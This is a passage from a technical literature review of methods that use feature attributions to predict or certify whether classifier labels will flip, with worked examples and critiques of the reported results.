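In *SoK*, a review of explanation methods for computer security, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) tested the idea with other attribution methods. They attacked one network for handwritten digits and another for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The spread of plain gradients differed between natural and attacked images. Thresholds on that spread, chosen for each dataset, flagged 82% to 94% of the attacked images, and between 83% and nearly 100% of the flagged images were attacked. For Integrated Gradients, the difference in spread was not statistically significant.

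The rules also did not transfer between datasets. On the digits, Bhusal and colleagues flagged an image if the median absolute deviation of its contributions was above 0.011. On the photographs, they flagged it if the deviation was below 0.75. The direction of the rule changed as well as the threshold, which a difference in scale alone would not explain. They add that the approach can't detect attacks of mixed confidence and doesn't suit larger images such as those in ImageNet.

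Yang and colleagues had reported competitive results with Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, although leave-one-out did better. The later result shows that the signal depends heavily on the set-up, but it doesn't refute the earlier one, because the two studies used different networks and mostly different attacks.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed attribution maps to two security experts. One saw little difference between the natural and attacked images, while the other thought the coloured pixels were concentrated in the natural image and scattered in the attacked one. Both criticised the maps, and one said they needed validation before being used for decisions.

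#### Spread is not concentration

The spread of the contributions depends on their overall size and their signs, whereas the entropy of their shares depends on neither.

The table compares the three film reviews with a fourth, case D, in which 50 words contribute +0.1 each and 50 contribute −0.08 each. The contributions again sum to 1.0.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
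| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Effective number of features | 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 99 |

Cases A and B are at opposite extremes of concentration, but both have an interquartile range of zero. Cases B and D are about equally diffuse, but only case D has a large interquartile range, because many of its features oppose each other. Yang and colleagues measure what they call "feature disagreement", which is closer to cancellation than to concentration. Their results are therefore not evidence that diffuse attributions indicate fragile labels.

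### Fragility certificates

*Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) tests ordinary predictions instead of attacked ones. It focuses on tabular data, where a field may be missing, out of date or unreliable. Its "certificate" records how a prediction responds to a stated series of removals, but does not guarantee that the label will stay the same under other changes.

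They construct it as follows:

1. They group all the columns that come from the same original field, so that "occupation", for example, is removed as a whole.
2. They remove each group on its own, by replacing it with a baseline such as the training average, and record how much the margin falls.
3. They sort the groups by this drop and remove them cumulatively, starting with the largest, up to a default of ten groups.
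4. They record the flip budget, which is the number of removals at which the label first changes. If it never changes, they record one more than the maximum number of removals.
5. They calculate the margin-collapse area, the average fraction of the margin lost along the way.

With *m* for the original margin, *m*ₖ for the margin of the original label after *k* removals, and *K* for the maximum number of removals, the margin-collapse area is

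$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\max\left(0,\frac{m-m_k}{|m|}\right)$$

If each word in the film reviews is its own group, the results with ten removals are:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip budget | 1 | 11 (no flip) | 1 |
| Margin-collapse area | 1.82 | 0.10 | 7.27 |

Case B would need 51 removals. The area can exceed 1 because the margin becomes negative after the label flips. Case C has the largest area because removing its one strong positive word leaves nothing to offset the strong negative word.

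Cenacchi and colleagues also weaken groups gradually and record the smallest weakening that flips the label. Their overall fragility index gives equal weight to this value, the flip budget and the margin-collapse area.

#### Why the margin matters as well as concentration

The flip budget uses the margin, but a concentration measure does not. Suppose contributions add up and all of them support the label. Removing the largest one flips the label if it is greater than the margin. With a threshold of 0 and a negative base value *b*, the contributions sum to *m* − *b*, so the top share has to satisfy

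$$p_{\max}>\frac{m}{m-b}$$

With the film reviews' base value of −0.5, the required share is 9% at a margin of 0.05, 50% at a margin of 0.5, and 81% at a margin of 2.2 (a probability of 0.90). Removing a top feature with a 30% share therefore flips the label only at the smallest of these margins.

The shape of the attribution matters less for removals as the margin approaches zero, because removing almost any supporting feature is then enough to flip the label. If case B had a margin of 0.05 and 100 equal contributions that summed to 0.55, removing ten words, rather than 51, would flip the label.

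#### Results

Cenacchi and colleagues measured fragility with three stress tests that were not part of the fragility index: masking random groups, dropping random values within groups, and adding limited noise. They counted a prediction as brittle if its confidence was at least 0.90 and at least one test flipped the label or halved the margin. The experiments covered seven datasets, including income, credit and electricity data, and several kinds of classifier.

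A second test used fields that are sometimes missing or marked "unknown" in the original data. Cenacchi and colleagues replaced these fields with the baseline and applied the same definition of brittle.

These are the average AUROCs for several ways of ranking the predictions:

| Ranking by | Stress tests | Naturally missing fields |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Largest drop from removing one group | 0.66 | 0.66 |
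| Concentration of grouped SHAP values | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Margin-collapse area | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Overall fragility index | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The grouped SHAP ranking is the most direct test of whether an attribution's shape predicts a label change. It adds up the absolute SHAP values in each group and measures the share of the total in the most influential groups. In the stress tests, a brittle prediction had a more concentrated attribution than a non-brittle one 72% of the time.

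The overall index did better still, improving on grouped SHAP by 0.20 in the stress tests and 0.13 for missing fields. Cenacchi and colleagues emphasise a larger improvement of 0.405, but that is over the best alternative in their main comparison, which included only measures of confidence. The index also requires many extra runs of the classifier on altered inputs, so its success doesn't show that the attribution alone contains the same information.

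In a smaller experiment on three datasets, the flip budget alone had an AUROC of 0.81, higher than either of the index's other two components, and the full index had an AUROC of 0.98.

#### Limits of the evidence

These results have little bearing on borderline predictions. A confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a log-odds margin of at least 2.2, so none of the film reviews, which had a probability of 0.62, could have counted as brittle.

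The definition of brittle would not work well near the boundary either, because it divides the loss of margin by the original margin. A prediction with a margin of 0.02 loses half of it when the log-odds fall by just 0.01, so almost every borderline prediction would count as brittle. The definition also counts some confident predictions as brittle when their labels are not close to flipping. For example, a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.75 halves the margin. The published AUROCs combine such cases with actual flips.

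The stress tests are also not fully independent of the fragility index. If removing one field flips the label, randomly masking that field will usually flip it too. The overlap is greater in the missing-field test because, although the data determined which fields to remove, Cenacchi and colleagues replaced them using the same rule as in the certificate. Both tests therefore favour removal-based measures over the margin, and possibly over SHAP.

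The confidence baseline is probably stronger than its AUROC of 0.32 on the credit-default data implies. Reversing the ranking would give 0.68. In a separate test, Cenacchi and colleagues reviewed the 20% of confident predictions that each measure ranked as most suspect. Those ranked by margin included 34% of the brittle cases, against 20% expected by chance. This suggests that the AUROC calculation treated high confidence as the sign of brittleness. Even so, reversing the average AUROC for confidence in the stress tests gives only about 0.55, so the concentration of SHAP values seems to add information among confident predictions.

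Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The margin-collapse area has an AUROC of 0.59 in one table and 0.76 in another, for what appears to be the same test. Cenacchi and colleagues also compared their flip budgets with an exhaustive search on 2,048 predictions, and report that the budget was exactly right in 87% of cases and too high in 9%. These add up to 96%, but they should add up to 100%, because a budget can't be lower than the minimum number of removals needed to flip the label.

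The procedure also handles redundant fields poorly, as Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge. Removing just one of them has no effect, so the initial ranking can't distinguish them from irrelevant fields. The procedure may then remove many irrelevant fields before the redundant ones and overestimate the flip budget.

### Sensitivity behind a negligible effect

A feature can have almost no effect on the current prediction and still matter if something else about the input changes. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), short for "decomposition of evidence, contradiction and fragility", proposes a way to detect this.

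DECAF compares two versions of an input that differ in one factor, such as the background of a photograph. Both start from the same uninformative state, such as a blurred image, and become clearer in parallel steps. At each step *t*, DECAF records the difference between the model's outputs:

$$r(t)=q\big(x^+(t)\big)-q\big(x^-(t)\big)$$

Here *q* is the model's output, and *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are the two versions. The final difference, *d*, is between the complete inputs. If *d* is large enough to matter, differences with the same sign as *d* count as evidence and those with the opposite sign as contradiction. If *d* is negligible, all the differences along the way count as fragility.

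For example, suppose the cut-off for a negligible effect is 0.02. If the differences at three steps are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the final effect of 0.3 is above the cut-off, so the average evidence is 0.13 and the average contradiction is 0.07. If the differences are 0.2, −0.2 and 0.01, the final effect is below the cut-off, so the average fragility is 0.14. Comparing only the complete inputs would suggest that the factor in the second example hardly matters.

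#### A test on 135 classifiers

Lei You tested DECAF on forest cover data with two artificial yes-or-no features added, a context and a candidate factor. The 135 classifiers included linear models, tree-based models and neural networks. For 45 of them, the training data made the factor nearly irrelevant in one context, while its influence in the other context varied between versions of the data.

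The outcome, hidden sensitivity, was how often predictions changed in the other context among inputs for which the factor had a negligible effect in the first. DECAF's fragility had a rank correlation of 0.97 with hidden sensitivity, compared with 0.48 for SHAP.

The results for the version of the data designed to produce the most fragility show how much the classifiers differed:

| Classifier | Fragility | Predictions that changed |
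|---|---|---|
| Histogram gradient boosting | 0.180 | 62% |
| XGBoost | 0.163 | 55% |
| Random forest | 0.062 | 33% |
| Neural network | 0.080 | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 0.0001 | 0% |

Without an interaction term, logistic regression cannot represent a factor that matters in only one context. It instead gave the factor a substantial effect in the first context, so almost none of the model's inputs counted as having a negligible effect.

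Other measures did nearly as well as DECAF. A simpler summary called OppMass had a correlation of 0.965, and a measure of interaction based on standard effect plots had one of 0.94. SHAP interaction values, which try to measure interactions directly, did much worse, with a correlation of 0.07 on the 27 tree-based models. SHAP's difficulty with interactions, which also appeared in Delaunay's planted rules, therefore may not explain its weak result.

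These correlations compare whole classifiers, so they show that fragility can identify which of 45 models have a hidden dependence, but not which of a single model's predictions will flip. The SHAP comparison also doesn't test concentration, because it concerns the importance of a single factor.

#### A test on individual images

Another experiment tested individual pairs of photographs that differed only in their background. Lei You selected pairs for which the background changed the output by less than 0.02, then applied background distortions that DECAF had not used. A pair counted as sensitive if any distortion changed the predicted class or moved the probability of the true class by at least 0.20. Fragility predicted which pairs were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.64 for SmoothGrad and 0.43 for the total size of the differences along the way.

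The last comparison is puzzling because, when the final effect is negligible, fragility equals the total size of the differences by definition, so the two measures should rank these pairs identically. The gap might arise if the comparison averaged over several pairs or included pairs with a larger final effect, whose fragility is defined as zero. In the second case, part of the 0.88 would come from that definition.

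A prediction's fragility also depends on how the images are revealed. When Lei You revealed them patch by patch instead of gradually sharpening the whole image, evidence stayed about the same but fragility more than quadrupled. *DECAF* cautions that fragility may have several causes, including uncertainty near the decision boundary. Without a comparison at equal margins, high fragility could be partly due to the prediction being borderline.

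### Borderline predictions with equal margins

A limited literature search found no study that tests whether the shape of attributions predicts which labels will flip among borderline predictions with the same margin.

Lei You's *DECAF* compared 8,289 sets of cases whose total responses differed by at most 5%, then checked whether the largest of the three components agreed with the model's observed behaviour. The largest component agreed in 96% of cases, compared with 35% for the total alone. Researchers could adapt this design by matching predictions on margin and comparing concentrated attributions with diffuse ones.

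Such a study could select predictions with log-odds between 0.4 and 0.6 and compute their attributions in log-odds, to avoid differences caused by saturation. It would count only actual flips, not losses of margin. It could fill missing fields with values from other people in the data, while using a fixed baseline for the attribution. It should also report how well the margin divided by the gradient ranks the same predictions, since this estimate of the flip distance needs only one backward pass in a neural network.

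The study would need to test several kinds of input change separately. In a linear classifier, among predictions with equal margins, concentrated attributions should predict flips when a single field is missing and takes its baseline value. Flips from a coordinated shift or random measurement noise depend on the weights, so showing that concentration predicts flips from missing fields would not show that it also predicts flips from noise.

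## Tests and guarantees that start from an attribution

An analyst can also use an attribution to choose which changes to try, then measure the prediction's stability by running the classifier on the changed inputs and recording whether the label stays the same. Fragility certificates work this way, as do several methods that produce a confidence value or a mathematical guarantee.

### Attribution-based confidence

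Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure of how far to trust a single prediction. It needs only the trained network, without training data or a second model. The idea is that a trustworthy prediction should survive changes close to the input. An image has far too many features to try every change, so the method mostly changes the features to which the network seems most sensitive:

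1. Compute each feature's contribution φⱼ to the logit of the predicted class, with a baseline of zero.
2. Divide each contribution by the feature's value *x*ⱼ, and rescale the absolute results so that they sum to 1.
3. Make many altered copies of the input, resetting feature *j* to its baseline with the resulting probability *P*ⱼ.
4. Run the network on the copies and report the share that keep the original label.

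$$P_j=\frac{|\phi_j/x_j|}{\sum_k|\phi_k/x_k|}$$

For a linear score with a zero baseline, φⱼ/*x*ⱼ is the feature's weight. The method therefore favours features with steep slopes over features with large contributions. Jha and colleagues show that the ratio also approximates the slope in other networks if the attribution is complete and its linear part dominates, which lets them ignore second derivatives.

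The linearity assumption fails when a feature saturates. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the ratio at *x* = 2 is 0.5, but the slope is 0. Jha and colleagues consider this an advantage because the method still tests saturated features. But the ratio is then the average slope between the baseline and the input, so it predicts the effect of resetting the feature to its baseline better than the effect of a slight shift.

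The method also can't test a feature that is already at its baseline, such as the steep feature hidden in one version of case A, because the ratio is undefined and resetting the feature changes nothing.

#### Unfamiliar and altered images

Jha and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier on pictures of clothing and letters, which it could only mislabel. Rejecting every prediction with a confidence of 0.85 or less would discard 30% of the digits and still accept 19% of the clothing and 26% of the letters. In another experiment, they rotated digits by up to 50 degrees, and confidence and accuracy both fell as the angle increased.

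Confidence also fell on images altered by attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and *DeepFool*. Jha and colleagues added a patch to 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make the network classify them as a banana, a toaster or a baseball, and confidence was low for most of the patched images. In one case, the patch made the network label a sailing boat a banana, and resetting highly ranked pixels often restored the correct label. They observe that such errors often depend on a small, concentrated set of features, which a reset test is well suited to detect.

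These experiments test whether confidence is low when the network is likely to be wrong, but not whether it predicts label flips under some other change, and they don't separate borderline predictions from confident ones. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include the measure in an appendix on confidence measures in their report on safety arguments for autonomous systems.

#### Opposite results at the same margin

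In case A, the only contributing feature has all the probability, so every altered copy resets it. The score falls to −0.5 and the label flips, giving a confidence of 0. In case B, a single reset only lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.49, so the label never flips and the confidence is 1.

But shifting every feature in case B by slightly more than 0.05 flips the label, while case A keeps its label under a shift of almost 0.5. Attribution-based confidence therefore ranks the two predictions in the wrong order for coordinated shifts. It also does not predict the effect of random noise, which flips both labels equally often.

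With a linear score and one reset per copy, the confidence has a simple formula:

$$\text{confidence}=1-\frac{\sum_{j:\,\phi_j>m}|w_j|}{\sum_j|w_j|}$$

where *m* is the margin and *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j*. Only features that contribute more than the margin reduce it. In case C, the two decisive features have equal absolute weights, and resetting the positive one flips the label while resetting the negative one doesn't, so the confidence is 0.5.

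Under this formula, the confidence also gives little warning as a diffuse prediction approaches the threshold. If the margin in case B shrinks while the base value stays at −0.5 and the 100 contributions stay equal, the confidence remains 1 until the margin is about 0.005. Each contribution then exceeds the margin, and the confidence drops straight to 0. Resetting several features per copy would give an earlier warning, but the analyst would have to choose how many.

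### Revealing hidden features

Other methods keep only a short list of features from the attribution, such as the quarter with the largest contributions. The analyst hides the other features, notes the label, then reveals some of the hidden features and checks whether the label changes. This is very different from shifting every value slightly, because the test starts from a mostly blank input.

Explanations can fail this test easily. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, used SHAP to select a quarter of a goldfish photograph. The network classified that quarter alone as a goldfish, but revealing one more square patch changed the prediction to "axolotl".

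Xue and colleagues call an explanation incrementally stable with radius *r* if revealing up to *r* unselected features, whichever they are, doesn't change the label given by the selected features alone. An explanation is decrementally stable with radius *r* if hiding up to *r* unselected features from the full input always gives that same label. Later work calls incremental stability "hard stability".

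Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of patches grows. If 16 of 64 patches are selected, each of the other 48 can be either revealed or hidden, which gives 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion.

#### Multiplicative smoothing

Xue and colleagues avoid this search by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier makes random copies of the input in which each feature survives with probability λ, and averages the original classifier's class probabilities over the copies. Revealing a feature matters only in the copies that keep it, so it cannot change any class probability by more than λ. In the worst case, each revealed feature lowers the leading class by λ and raises the runner-up by λ. The label is therefore safe up to a radius of

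$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the smoothed classifier's two highest class probabilities for the masked input. With λ = 0.25 and a gap of 0.6, the radius is 1.2, which covers one revealed feature.

If each feature were kept or dropped independently, computing the exact average would require all 2ⁿ masks for *n* features. But the proof doesn't require independence, so Xue and colleagues use a single random number to decide which features to keep. Their version needs only 64 runs of the original classifier.

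The gap cannot exceed 1, so λ must be at most 0.5 to cover even one feature. This limit is a serious obstacle for borderline predictions. At λ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier gives each of the three film reviews a probability of exactly 0.5, even with every word visible, because dropping words moves the score towards the negative base value. At any lower λ, it labels all three reviews negative. Smoothing would therefore remove the prediction the analyst wanted to certify, unless the classifier had learned to handle missing words.

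Experiments with larger models show the same trade-off in a milder form. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a lower λ increased the certified radius but reduced accuracy, more for the ResNet50 network than for the transformer-based networks. The guarantees were very conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched directly for label changes in 250 photographs, revealing up to half the image often left the label unchanged.

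#### Soft stability

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) measure how often revealing features changes the label, rather than whether it ever does. The stability rate τᵣ is the share of all combinations of up to *r* revealed features that leave the label unchanged, and a rate of 1 is hard stability.

The analyst can estimate the rate for any classifier, with no smoothing. The algorithm draws *N* combinations at random, runs the classifier on each and reports the share that keep the label. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

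$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε = δ = 0.1, this is ln(20)/0.02, or 150 runs. Halving the error ε to 0.05 raises the number to 600. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features, so a large image needs no more runs than a short text.

Jin and colleagues also describe a test for hard stability, but it allows exceptions. If 22 random combinations all keep the label, the analyst can be 90% confident that at most 10% of the combinations would change it. If 150 all keep it, the limit falls to about 1.5%.

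An explanation can satisfy such limits even if revealing a few particular features would change the prediction. Suppose an explanation selects 49 of an image's 196 patches, and one of the 147 hidden patches flips the label whenever it is revealed. The explanation isn't hard stable even at a radius of 1. But at a radius of 2, only 1.4% of the combinations include that patch, so the stability rate is 0.986, and a sample of 150 random combinations has a 13% chance of missing the patch.

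Jin and colleagues applied the algorithm to 2,000 photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and to 10,653 tweets. On the photographs, features chosen by LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by those from gradient-based methods, and all beat random selection. On the tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. For both kinds of data, sampling usually gave informative results at much larger radii than multiplicative smoothing, whose guarantees cover at most 1/(2λ) features.

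Light smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, still generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues partly explain this by proving that the stability rate is at least 1 − *Q*/γ, where *Q* measures how strongly the hidden features act and γ is the distance of the output from the decision boundary. Smoothing reduces *Q* to at most λ*Q*. Because γ is in the denominator, the guarantee is weak for a masked input close to the boundary, and smoothing can also shrink γ, as it did for the film reviews.

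#### Stable explanations of fragile labels

A high stability rate doesn't imply a stable prediction. When an analyst keeps the top 25 words in case A, which include the decisive word, the other 75 have no effect. The stability rate is therefore 1 at every radius, but removing the decisive word flips the label.

In case B, any 25 words give a score of −0.25, so the masked review has the wrong label. Revealing up to 24 more words leaves the label wrong, so the stability rate is again 1. The rate compares each revealed version only with the masked input, so the analyst has to check separately that the masked input keeps the original label, a property Xue and colleagues call consistency.

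Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how many features the analyst selects and how the software hides the rest. They tested only the top 25% of features and only square image patches. They also caution that a statistical guarantee may not be enough when an adversary could choose the worst combination.

### Sufficient explanations with a minimum confidence

Logic-based methods give guarantees without sampling. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the label whatever values the other features take, and removing any one of them from the set would lose that guarantee. The masking tests only replace the other features with a baseline.

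The usual algorithm starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a solver searches for values of the freed features that would flip the label. If none exist, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again. The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. An attribution can supply that order, for instance by putting the features with the smallest contributions first. A poor ranking may give a longer explanation, but the features that remain fixed still guarantee the label.

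Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, point out that the guarantee covers only the label. Their example is two irises that a model classifies as *Iris setosa*. The flowers have the same petal length and width but slightly different sepals, and the model gives one a 0.02 probability of being another species and the other 0.49. The petal measurements alone are a sufficient explanation for both predictions, even though the first is confident and the second is borderline.

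The minimum confidence threshold is the score closest to the decision boundary among all inputs that match the explanation. An optimiser finds it by searching over the features that the explanation leaves free to vary. An analyst can also set a required confidence level in advance, and the algorithm then frees a feature only if the minimum confidence still meets that level.

If each word in case B can only be present or absent, the 51 words that guarantee the positive label ensure a score of only 0.01, or a probability of 0.5025. Guaranteeing half the original score takes 75 words, and guaranteeing all of it takes 100. In case A, one word guarantees the full score of 0.5. No explanation can guarantee more than the input's own score, so the guarantee for a borderline prediction is always weak.

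Chagas and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees, explaining 100 predictions per class on each of four datasets. The table shows averages for the positive class, with the required level set at 75% of each input's score:

| Dataset (features) | Model's confidence | Ordinary explanation: guaranteed confidence | Ordinary explanation: size | 75% level: guaranteed confidence | 75% level: size |
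|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

Ordinary explanations thus often covered inputs close to the decision boundary, even when the model was confident about the input being explained. The explanations became 44% longer on Spambase and more than twice as long on Mushroom. Chagas and colleagues call the increase modest, but they measure it against the total number of features rather than the original length.

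A stronger guarantee doesn't always require more features. Depending on the dataset and class, 1% to 34% of the predictions had another explanation of the same size with a higher minimum confidence. In one example from the Adult income data, the model's confidence was 0.98. An explanation with five features guaranteed a confidence of at least 0.51, while a partly different set of six guaranteed at least 0.89.

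The guarantee holds only if the fixed features keep their exact values, so it doesn't cover a slight shift in all features or measurement error in the features the explanation names.

### Conformal selection of features

Solvers scale poorly to large image networks, so Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, use calibration data instead. For each calibration image, they look for the highest attribution threshold at which the pixels above it alone reproduce the predicted class. They then choose a single threshold no higher than those of about 95% of the images (the user can change this level) and keep the pixels above it in every new image.

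The method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use past errors to derive guarantees for new cases. Alkhatib and Lowry prove that if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the chance of leaving out a pixel needed for the prediction is at most 5%.

In practice, the selected regions often reproduced the prediction less than 95% of the time. With FastSHAP, which estimates Shapley values quickly, the rate across six datasets was 85% to 98% for individual pixels and 91% to 97% for superpixels (groups of similar neighbouring pixels). With another attribution method, the rate was 79% for individual pixels in photographs of dogs and cats.

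The goldfish example suggests a reason. The proof assumes that a lower threshold works whenever a higher one does, because it keeps all the same pixels and more. But the extra pixels can change the label, so the lower threshold may fail even when the higher one works.

A reader learns very little from a selection that covers nearly the whole image, since keeping the whole image would always reproduce the label. With superpixels, FastSHAP's selections covered on average 24% of the image on an animal dataset but 95% on a flower dataset. Kernel SHAP's selections covered about 95% or more on all six datasets.

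The 95% guarantee, where it holds, is an average over all images, so selections may fail more often for borderline ones. If a tenth of the images were borderline, selections could fail on 32% of those and 2% of the rest and still have an overall error rate of 5%. A shared threshold also works badly for case B, where all contributions are 0.01, because it selects either every word or none.

### Measures that need no attribution

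Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure how wrong a model could be before its prediction changed. They consider generative classifiers, such as naïve Bayes, which estimate the joint probability *p*(*c*, *x*) of each class *c* and input *x*. They mix the model's distribution with an arbitrary other distribution, giving the latter a share ε, and find the smallest ε that could change the predicted class. The answer needs no search:

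$$\varepsilon=\frac{d}{1+d},\qquad d=p(c_1,x)-p(c_2,x)$$

where *c*₁ is the predicted class and *c*₂ the runner-up.

This measure can differ between predictions with the same margin. Suppose two inputs both have class probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, but according to the model, one makes up 10% of the data and the other 0.1%. Then ε is about 0.024 for the common input and 0.00024 for the rare one, because a smaller error in the model could change the prediction for the rare input.

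For naïve Bayes, Detavernier and De Bock also propose a version that alters the class frequencies and each feature's distribution separately and can respond to conflicting evidence. With two equally common classes and two features, ε is 0.034 when the features have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in the predicted class and 0.5 and 0.4 in the other. When the evidence conflicts, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.278 in the predicted class and 0.222 and 0.9 in the other, the margin is the same but ε is 0.030. The difference is small but fits Sharma and Bilgic's results on conflicting evidence.

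Detavernier and De Bock compared their two measures with five measures of uncertainty, using naïve Bayes on artificial data with three classes and four features. They report that their measures still identified unreliable predictions when the training set was small or came from a different distribution, while the uncertainty measures got worse. The experiment was about wrong predictions, and the perturbation applies to the model, so neither shows how far the input can change before the label flips.

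An analyst can estimate the flip rate under random changes to the input by sampling those changes. The formula for *N* also applies to noisy copies of an input, so 150 runs estimate the flip rate to within 0.1 with 90% probability, regardless of the number of features. That error is too large to distinguish the 2.3% flip rate of cases A and B from the 7.9% of case C. Reducing it to 0.02 would require about 3,750 runs by the same formula.

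Sampling is far less suited to finding worst-case changes. If every feature in case B moves by slightly more than 0.05 in a random direction, the label flips only when all or very nearly all of the 100 moves push the score toward the decision boundary. The chance that all 100 do is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. For a linear classifier, the flip-distance formula makes sampling unnecessary.

The methods differ both in what they guarantee and in what they cost:

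| Method | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based confidence | None; estimates how often resets keep the label | One attribution and one run per altered copy |
| Multiplicative smoothing | Revealing up to *r* hidden features never changes the smoothed classifier's label | 64 runs and some loss of accuracy |
| Soft stability | The estimated stability rate is within 0.1 of the true rate, with 90% probability | One attribution and 150 runs for each radius |
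| Sufficient explanation with minimum confidence | The score never falls below the chosen level while the fixed features keep their values | One optimisation per feature, on a model that a solver can handle |
| Conformal selection | The selected pixels reproduce the label at the chosen average rate, if extra pixels never change it | Attributions for about 900 to 3,200 calibration images |
| Robustness quantification | The label survives any error in the model's distribution smaller than ε | A short calculation, but only for generative classifiers |
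| Sampling random noise | The estimated flip rate is within 0.1 of the true rate, with 90% probability | 150 runs |
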